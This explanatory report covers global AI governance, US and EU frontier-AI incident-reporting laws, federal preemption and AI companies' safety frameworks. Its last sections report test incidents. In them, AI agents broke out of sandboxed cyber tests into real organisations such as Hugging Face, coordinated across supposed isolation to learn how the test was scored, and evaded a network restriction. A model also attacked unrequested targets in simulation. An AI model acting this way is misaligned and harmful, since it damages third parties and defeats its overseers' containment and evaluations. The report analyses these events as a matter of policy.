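The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a political forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as a pair. The panel has 40 members and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with its first full assessment due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. It must present its findings at every meeting of the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

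The Dialogue has brought governments together but has not produced agreement. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs reported after the Geneva meeting that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second meeting is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations between governments to find common priorities before a UN review in September 2027.

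Linking the two bodies helps only if governments trust the science. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks this is difficult. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that scientists need freedom from political influence, that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, and that an institution that fails to keep this balance loses its authority.

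The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is smaller and more technical. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024, and it has since run joint tests of AI models. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member, but Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO.

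The United States and China also agreed on a bilateral dialogue, which The Business Times dates to 26 September 2026. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The American account of the agreement includes a channel for AI incidents, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. Two countries can respond faster than a conference of nearly two hundred, and these two have most of the leading AI companies. But other countries cannot take part, and either side can end the dialogue.

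### What several bodies do and what none does

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | UNESCO, the OECD, the G7, ASEAN and many others |
| Scientific assessment | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Political talks | The Global Dialogue, the AI summits, BRICS, WAICO, and the United States with China |
| Training and access for poorer countries | UN agencies, WAICO and individual governments |
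| Joint testing of models | The network of institutes, for its own members |
| Warnings about incidents | The US-China channel, for two countries |
| Worldwide inspection of AI developers | Nobody |
| Settling clashes between the bodies above | Nobody |

Institutions overlap most in issuing principles and guidelines, which is also the easiest function to perform. The UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Another set of principles does little harm in itself, but it takes up officials' time and gives governments one more document to sign instead of accepting a duty.

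Other duplication is more useful. Poorer countries need much more training than any one body provides, so the 5,000 training places that China has promised developing countries over five years probably add to what the UN offers. Comparing two scientific assessments can reveal mistakes in either if different people write them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His dual role should make needless contradictions between the two less likely, but it makes them less independent.

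The last two rows are empty for political reasons. Inspection would require the leading AI powers to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology, and a body that could settle clashes would need authority over institutions those powers founded. Merging the existing organisations would provide neither the access nor the authority. It could also make a gap harder to see, because a central body might have a formal mandate to inspect but no inspectors.

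### Merge, accept or strengthen?

At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2014, Stewart Patrick argued for "good enough" global governance, in which states use whatever mix of formal and informal bodies can get something done. In 2024, he and Emma Klein wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that AI would probably be governed by a regime complex rather than a single institution. They accepted this with reservations because it could lead to incoherence and forum shopping.

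In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Cameron Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution were more enthusiastic. They preferred a distributed network of forums to a central UN body because a network can adapt as the technology changes. A network suits the bodies that write standards and compare tests, but it works less well where a country gains by staying outside, since it has no way to make that country join.

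Huw Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward*, called the existing regime complex weak and proposed strengthening its institutions and the coordination among them rather than creating a new central institution. They argued that competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities would get in the way of anything more ambitious.

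The same obstacles limit how far anyone can strengthen the existing bodies, but strengthening them doesn't need everyone's consent at once. The network of institutes can train more testers without asking China, and WAICO can help its members regulate AI without asking the United States. A new central body would need both countries from the start, and they would probably agree only to a weak one. Cihon and colleagues warn that such a body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might hinder better attempts later.

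They also point out that a central body could cover a single narrow subject, such as the computing power used to train AI models. The case for creating such a body would be stronger than the case for another forum for principles, because the table lists nothing for that subject. It would still depend on the United States and China admitting its inspectors.

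## What happens when several governments regulate the same AI developer?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report serious incidents. A bill in the US Congress would also require reports to the federal government. Industry groups call the state laws a patchwork and want one national standard. Following one company through a month with serious incidents makes it easier to judge how much the laws conflict.

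### A theft in February

Suppose a Californian company called Plinth earns $2 billion a year from a large AI model that it sells across the United States and Europe. On Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers discover that somebody has copied the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and anyone needs to run the model. The thief can now use the model without Plinth's safeguards. On 8 February, a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. On 10 February, Plinth learns that the attackers used its model.

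The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
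- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

On 1 February the theft has injured nobody, so it fits none of these and Plinth doesn't have to tell California about it.

European rules are stricter on this point. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. If Plinth has signed, the European Commission's AI Office will know by 6 February, while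 California's emergency office may not be told until the theft injures someone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text follows California's closely but sets a much shorter deadline.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ | States match; EU covers more |
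| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Harmless difference |
| Theft that injures nobody | No report | Probably no report | 5 days | Gap in the states |
| Death resulting from a theft | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days | Harmless difference |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Harmless difference |

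Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports and public information about safety. It differs mainly in requiring developers to undergo independent audits, according to *A view from DC* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### What regulators would and wouldn't hear

Once the patient has died, Plinth must report to all three governments. The deadlines, counted from 10 February, are 13 February in New York, 20 February in Brussels and 25 February in California. California also requires Plinth to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if the attackers are still endangering lives.

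A company that files everywhere by 13 February meets all three of the longer deadlines. Plinth's lawyers must still track three reporting periods that start at slightly different moments. California's starts when the company discovers the incident, New York's when it concludes that one has occurred, and the European code's when it learns that its model was involved. An early report will also be less complete, although California accepts amended reports and companies are expected to update theirs under the European code. These duties do not contradict one another, because none of them forces Plinth to break one law to obey another.

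The gaps are more worrying. In this example, American state officials could spend nine days unaware that a thief had a dangerous model, during the period when a warning to hospitals might have helped. California can pass on only the reports it has received, whether to the federal government or to state agencies.

Suppose Plinth finds its weights on a server that has had no password for two weeks, and the logs show that nobody opened them. None of the laws in the table clearly requires a report, because there was no theft or harm. A regulator would learn a lot from this near miss, probably more than from another company's well-written safety policy.

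Other events are reportable in one place but not in another. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the incident probably falls below California's billion-dollar threshold, but the European code gives the developer 15 days to report serious harm to property.

California's enforcement also has a gap. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the California Legislature limited fines to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with annual revenue of $400 million could ignore the duty without risking a fine under the act.

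### The fight over preemption

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

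On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department set up the task force in January. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the onerous laws, but National Law Review reported in May that this work had stalled.

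An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that federal agencies can't repeal one on their own authority either. Pressure may still lead a state to change its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement before any court had ruled. Colorado was already revising the act, however, so the lawsuits may have changed little. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

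The White House directly opposed a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber.

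In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in a four-page legislative framework. The framework imposed no duties and preempted no laws, so its effect depended entirely on Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much longer proposal on 4 June. Their draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. States would at least not have remained barred from regulating model development after the federal duties lapsed.

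In July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the preemption clause targets.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Duration | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI | 10 years | The Senate removed it |
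| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically about developing models | 3 years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry in the sponsors' summary | No vote |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not released | Obernolte has not endorsed it |

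The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was then reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

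Congress looks unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that two of the three speakers on a December panel doubted it would do so within a year. The third, from industry, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

### Would a federal law help Plinth's regulators?

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is clearly stronger than California's law in one respect. It counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, and treats loss of control the same way. Plinth would therefore have had to report the theft itself.

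The penalties are higher too. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a report ten days late might cost Plinth $10 million, compared with $1 million in California. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the law. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, which California has no power to do under SB 53.

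The bill also defines a large developer differently, by combining revenue with spending on AI. A company that earned $60 million over the past three years and spent $2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill but not under California's law. A company that earned $700 million last year but spent only $300 million on AI over three years would count as large under California's law but not under the bill. Replacing one law with the other would add some companies and drop others, even if the computing threshold stayed the same.

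The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which could become a problem as training methods improve. If a developer in 2029 could train a model as capable as Plinth's with half of 10²⁶ operations, the federal duties wouldn't apply to that developer until Congress changed the law. The preemption clause in the July version might also stop California from filling the gap, leaving only Congress able to fix a problem that one state could otherwise have fixed.

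### One rulebook, many rulebooks or a minimum

Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, says the industry wants a harmonised national approach and that preemption is only a means to it. Keith reports his warning that states may define AI products differently and that smaller businesses may stop serving states where compliance is too difficult. This worry is reasonable for AI laws in general but applies much less to the frontier laws, which mostly don't cover small businesses.

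CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is mainly a forecast of economic growth, built on the group's own assumptions. It is little help in working out what a company like Plinth would save by filing one report instead of three.

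A more political objection is that large states end up setting the rules for everyone. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress complains that Democratic states have created a muddled national standard by default. He has a point, since a developer that trains one model for the whole country will often follow the strictest law everywhere, and voters in Texas have no say in what California requires.

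State lawmakers of both parties reply that Congress has had years to act. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, argues in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* that states see problems first and can respond quickly. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, calls states "laboratories of democracy" and says "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the proposed freeze, partly because they expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against other state laws.

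Some evidence suggests that states learn from one another. New York borrowed California's definitions, Illinois added independent audits, and the federal proposals then expanded on the audits. But lawmakers have so far copied one another's ideas without knowing how well they work. California's emergency office does not have to start publishing summaries of the incidents it reviews until 2027, so nobody can compare results yet.

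A federal minimum is meant to combine the two approaches. Congress would set duties that apply everywhere, and states could go further. Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts could then settle any direct contradictions in the usual way. If the minimum were high, states would have less reason to exceed it, and companies would get something close to a single standard. If it were low, companies would have to follow the federal law as well as all the state laws they have now.

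"Further" is also hard to define, because two laws can be harder to rank than two minimum wages. Suppose the federal law required a report of any theft of weights within 15 days, and a state required one within 72 hours, but only if the theft had injured someone. The state law would be faster but narrower. If a court judged it less protective overall, the 72-hour deadline would disappear, even though it takes nothing away from the federal duty. Comparing the laws one provision at a time would avoid some of these mistakes, but Trahan's full text will have to show whether she intends that.

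### How big is the patchwork?

Most state AI bills never become law, though David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills in 2026 as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions", according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. The magazine counts 1,136 bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them, and only 26 of those, about 2% of the bills introduced, regulated the private use or development of AI.

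| Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws regulating private AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| 2023–2025 | No total given | 276 | 33 |

Most of the other laws did things like fund research, create task forces or extend existing criminal law to AI-generated images. The three-year figures come from the Institute for Family Studies, which has a stake in a low count because its staff have argued against broad preemption. CCIA is on the other side, but its count for 2025 is almost the same, at 131 laws from 1,134 bills. The two camps disagree mainly about how much these numbers matter.

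The count alone can't settle that disagreement, because one broad law may cost a company more than twenty narrow ones. The figures also stop at 2025, before Connecticut passed a broad AI law over CCIA's objections. On catastrophic risk, though, Plinth faces only three state laws, which have much the same structure. The incident in February showed that gaps in these laws were a bigger problem than differences between them.

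Schruers' best example of a contradiction comes from online safety. Some laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the collection or retention of the personal information they would use to do so. Whether these laws really contradict each other depends on their wording. If a company may look at a driving licence but not keep it, it can check the date of birth, record "over 18" and delete the image. The laws then differ but don't conflict, like the two record-keeping laws that a DNA supplier could satisfy by keeping its records for six years.

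Two laws contradict each other if one demands a reliable check on users and the other forbids collecting any document that would make the check reliable. A conflict can also appear later, even if the company obeyed both laws at the time. If a privacy law made the company delete its evidence of a user check after 30 days, the company can't defend itself when a regulator asks for proof three years later.

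The FRONTIER Act comes closest of any bill to giving the industry a national standard, but it would not resolve the industry's clearest case of conflicting laws. It deals only with developers' duties on catastrophic risk, and it preserves state laws that protect minors.

### Europe's attempt to simplify

The EU has one AI law for 27 countries, but its rules and regulators still overlap. A manufacturer that puts AI into a medical device must satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. A developer that builds a chatbot on its own model may deal with the AI Office about the model and with national regulators about the chatbot.

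In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to reduce this kind of duplication. Under the proposal, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product when the same company makes them. A separate part of the package would create a single entry point for incident reports under several cybersecurity and data protection laws, so that a company could file once and the system would pass the report to the right authorities. The Commission also proposed allowing 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data.

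The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its most important effect was to delay the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loans, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponed duties include risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and suppliers' reports of serious incidents involving these systems.

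The Commission argued that companies could not prepare because the technical standards weren't ready. This justifies some delay, since companies that have to guess what a rule means may spend a lot of money on the wrong safeguards. But the sixteen-month delay means that a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 may lack protection that the original law promised, and medical device manufacturers will still have to reconcile two overlapping sets of rules when the duties begin.

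Plinth gains nothing from the delay in its own reporting, because the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

### Forty-five ways to report a cyberattack

Incident-reporting duties can accumulate even within one government, as they have in American cybersecurity. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Agencies had proposed seven more. Preempting state law would not have removed any of these requirements, because they were all federal.

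No company faces all 45, but one attack can trigger several. A bank has 36 hours to notify its federal regulator of a serious incident. If the bank belongs to a listed company, the parent has four business days to tell investors after deciding that the incident is material. If the hackers also took patient records from a health plan that the company runs, the plan has up to 60 days to notify the health department. These deadlines serve different purposes, and a regulator worried about a bank run needs to know sooner than an investor does, but the separate forms and definitions are harder to defend.

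Congress had already tried to make incident reporting more consistent in 2022, when it told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a general rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The same law created a council to coordinate the existing requirements. The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 report recommended a common definition, common deadlines and a common form, and suggested studying a single reporting portal.

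CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. More than three years after Congress acted, companies were still reporting under the old requirements, and the rule that was supposed to simplify them would at first add another. The law does let a company skip the report to CISA if it gives another agency substantially the same information within a similar time, but only if the two agencies have agreed to share reports.

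The California Legislature put a similar exemption into SB 53. The state's emergency office may accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. But the federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send California a copy of their reports. Plinth could therefore comply with both rules by reporting only to the federal government, and the emergency office might never see the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, California's attorney general could ask for the reports, but someone in the attorney general's office would still have to pass them to the people who warn the hospitals.

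## Do AI companies' safety programmes fit together?

Governments still leave most decisions about dangerous AI models to the companies that build them. Each leading company has a safety framework, a public document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model gains them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. The frameworks look alike, but their thresholds differ, and several let a company consider its rivals' behaviour.

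### Four sets of danger levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a year older, but OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach.

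| Company | Danger levels | What a level triggers | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Company plans, from misuse filters to logging all critical AI development work | The stricter industry-wide standard is only a recommendation |
| OpenAI | High (worsens existing risks) and Critical (creates new ones) | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | It may adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
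| Google | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Safeguards and a risk review before release, plus a written safety case at critical levels | It may count the rival's weak safeguards when judging its own added risk |
| Meta | Moderate or lower, High and Critical | No release at High until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate; limits on development too at Critical | It may re-evaluate safeguards as industry practices change |

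Google and Meta use "critical" to mean different things. Google calls a model critical if it gives people with modest resources enough help with a biological weapon to add severe expected harm. Meta would probably rate that model High, because it reserves Critical for models that are dangerous even during development or whose risk it can't reduce. A reader comparing the two ratings might wrongly conclude that Google's model was more dangerous.

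The thresholds for automated research differ in substance. One way to cross Anthropic's is to double the rate of AI progress. In its example, a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, so a doubled rate would multiply them by 81 (9 × 9). If AI systems sped progress up by only half, the factor would be 27 (9^1.5), and Anthropic's models would not cross the threshold this way. Google's lower research threshold requires only that progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates, so Google might act on the same evidence.

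Some dangers appear in one framework and not in another. OpenAI, Google and Meta each set levels for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's four thresholds don't include a separate one for them. Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, while Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had that year made testing for a model's potential to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. This variety helps if one company notices a danger that the others missed, but it doesn't help if the company with the dangerous model isn't looking for that danger.

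The programmes are vaguest at their highest risk levels. At its High level, Meta promises access controls and security protections to prevent theft of a model's weights, but at Critical, where the risk is greater, it promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical models. The gap became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

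### When a rival is less careful

If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025.

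Google reasons similarly about misuse. It considers its own release less likely to add much risk if another company's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. This is sometimes true, because if a rival's model already helps anyone who asks, a second model that does the same gives attackers little new help.

The trouble starts when the rival's safeguards are mediocre and not absent. Suppose 1,000 attackers try every available model, and each succeeds if any one model helps. Companies A and B start by blocking 95% of attackers each. If the models' mistakes are independent, and a, b and c are the shares that each company blocks, the number who get help is:

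1,000 × (1 − a × b × c)

| Event | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B have models | 95% | 95% | No model yet | 98 |
| C releases a weaker model | 95% | 95% | 50% | 549 |
| A relaxes its safeguards | 70% | 95% | 50% | 668 |
| B follows | 70% | 70% | 50% | 755 |
| C improves its safeguards | 70% | 70% | 95% | 535 |

A's decision helps 119 more attackers, and B's helps another 88. B's cut looks less harmful only because A has already made the industry worse, so each company that relaxes its safeguards makes it easier for the next to justify doing the same. When C fixes its model, 535 attackers still get help, compared with 143 if A and B had kept their original safeguards. C, which caused the problem, now has the strongest safeguards of the three and can use the same argument to weaken them.

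OpenAI's conditions should prevent some of this. An honest assessor would conclude that helping 119 more attackers meaningfully increases the risk, so A could not relax its safeguards under OpenAI's rules. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, under commercial pressure, and blocking 70% would still be "more protective" than C's 50%. Google doesn't promise to remain more protective than the rival or to announce that it has taken the rival into account.

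Google limits how far rivals' safeguards can justify weaker ones of its own. For models that could automate AI research, its list of factors for judging safeguards on use doesn't include rivals' safeguards, though it may still accept security against theft that matches what other companies provide. Google also measures misuse dangers against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't make Google's model look less capable on paper, though it can make weaker protection look sufficient.

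Anthropic also allows this kind of reasoning, which it calls marginal risk analysis, but its rules make the argument harder to use unnoticed. If the analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

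### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to make stronger promises, which did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The original version, which PC Gamer quotes, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

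On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended the unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

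The argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one of several close competitors may delay dangerous AI very little. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before anyone had tested it. Even without a pause, the pledge did some good by giving employees and outsiders a fixed standard to hold the company to.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and its current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is better than nothing, but any company is free to pause. The old pledge mattered because it limited Anthropic's freedom to choose whether to pause.

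### Promises that pull upwards

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three conditional promises:

- If it is clearly alone in having, or being about to have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, for as long as it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
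- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause, because they commit Anthropic to do more when others behave well. If several companies made the same promises, each would have a reason to go first, knowing that the others would follow.

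Suppose three companies adopt a costly precaution, and each gains $10 million a month from the safer market as long as all three keep to it. A company that secretly stops gains $50 million a month until the others notice and stop too. If they notice after one month, it has earned $50 million, as much as it would have earned in five months of keeping to the precaution. If they notice after a year, it has earned $600 million, which would otherwise have taken five years. The strength of a promise to keep to the precaution as long as the others do therefore depends on how well the companies can see what the others are doing.

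Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so one secretive company is enough to prevent it from taking effect. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the promise would take effect only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines by its threshold for automated research. Neither would cover a model that was dangerous only because it could break into computers. Anthropic has also not promised to delay if several companies have highly capable models and some of those companies are careless.

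### Tests that reached real systems

Companies often have to remove some of a model's safeguards to find out whether the model is dangerous. A model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to do it, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Meta therefore may test versions trained not to refuse. This is good practice, but a test can then combine a model's most dangerous abilities with its weakest safeguards, so containment depends mostly on the sealed test environment.

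That arrangement failed badly in July 2026. During a test of their cyberattack abilities, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

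METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. If so, the test meant to reveal a danger had also given the agents a reason to cause harm.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

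More testing makes such accidents more likely unless isolation improves too. If each test had a 1% chance of reaching a real system, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one escape would be about 39% over 50 tests and 87% over 200. A law or company policy that quadrupled the number of dangerous tests could therefore improve knowledge of the models while making a real attack much more likely.

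But giving up these tests would be a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, The Next Web reported. The test revealed a serious problem without harming any real organisation.

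### Was there a common cause?

Companies that hire the same contractor can end up with the same mistake, as the earlier arithmetic on common-cause failure showed. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, is an obvious possible source of such a mistake because by 2025 it had tested both Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for cyberattack abilities.

Those earlier contracts make a shared failure possible but don't establish one. If Irregular set up the environments behind both companies' breaches, and the same fault let the models out, that would be a common-cause failure in the strict sense. If it set up only one company's tests, its role couldn't explain the other company's breach. Anthropic's tests are described as "misconfigured", while METR's account of OpenAI's tests focuses on agents that communicated despite their supposed isolation. The two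 problems could have the same technical origin, but the descriptions alone give little reason to assume so.

A broader explanation for both failures is easier to defend. Both companies relied heavily on isolation after weakening other protections or making them irrelevant, and each company's isolation failed against a model trained to be good at breaking into computer systems. Hiring a different contractor would not remove that weakness. A second, independent barrier between the test and the internet might, and so might a monitor outside the test environment that could stop the test.

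### Four attempts at repair

| Repair | Who checks it | What happens if one company leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | The company that pauses | Rivals can carry on regardless |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts, within the access they get | Outsiders lose sight of that company |
| Shared incident information | Nobody checks that it is complete | The others lose its warnings and may share less |
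| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

Several companies paused or delayed work on their models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent got around a network restriction during training, it paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and some higher-risk training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

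These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage when no law or agreement requires it. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and the pauses did not bind anyone else. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, though it restricted access at first. Anthropic's halt also had a drawback for safety, because a company that stops outside cyber tests learns less about the models it already has.

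Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, would make it easier to see whether rivals keep their promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

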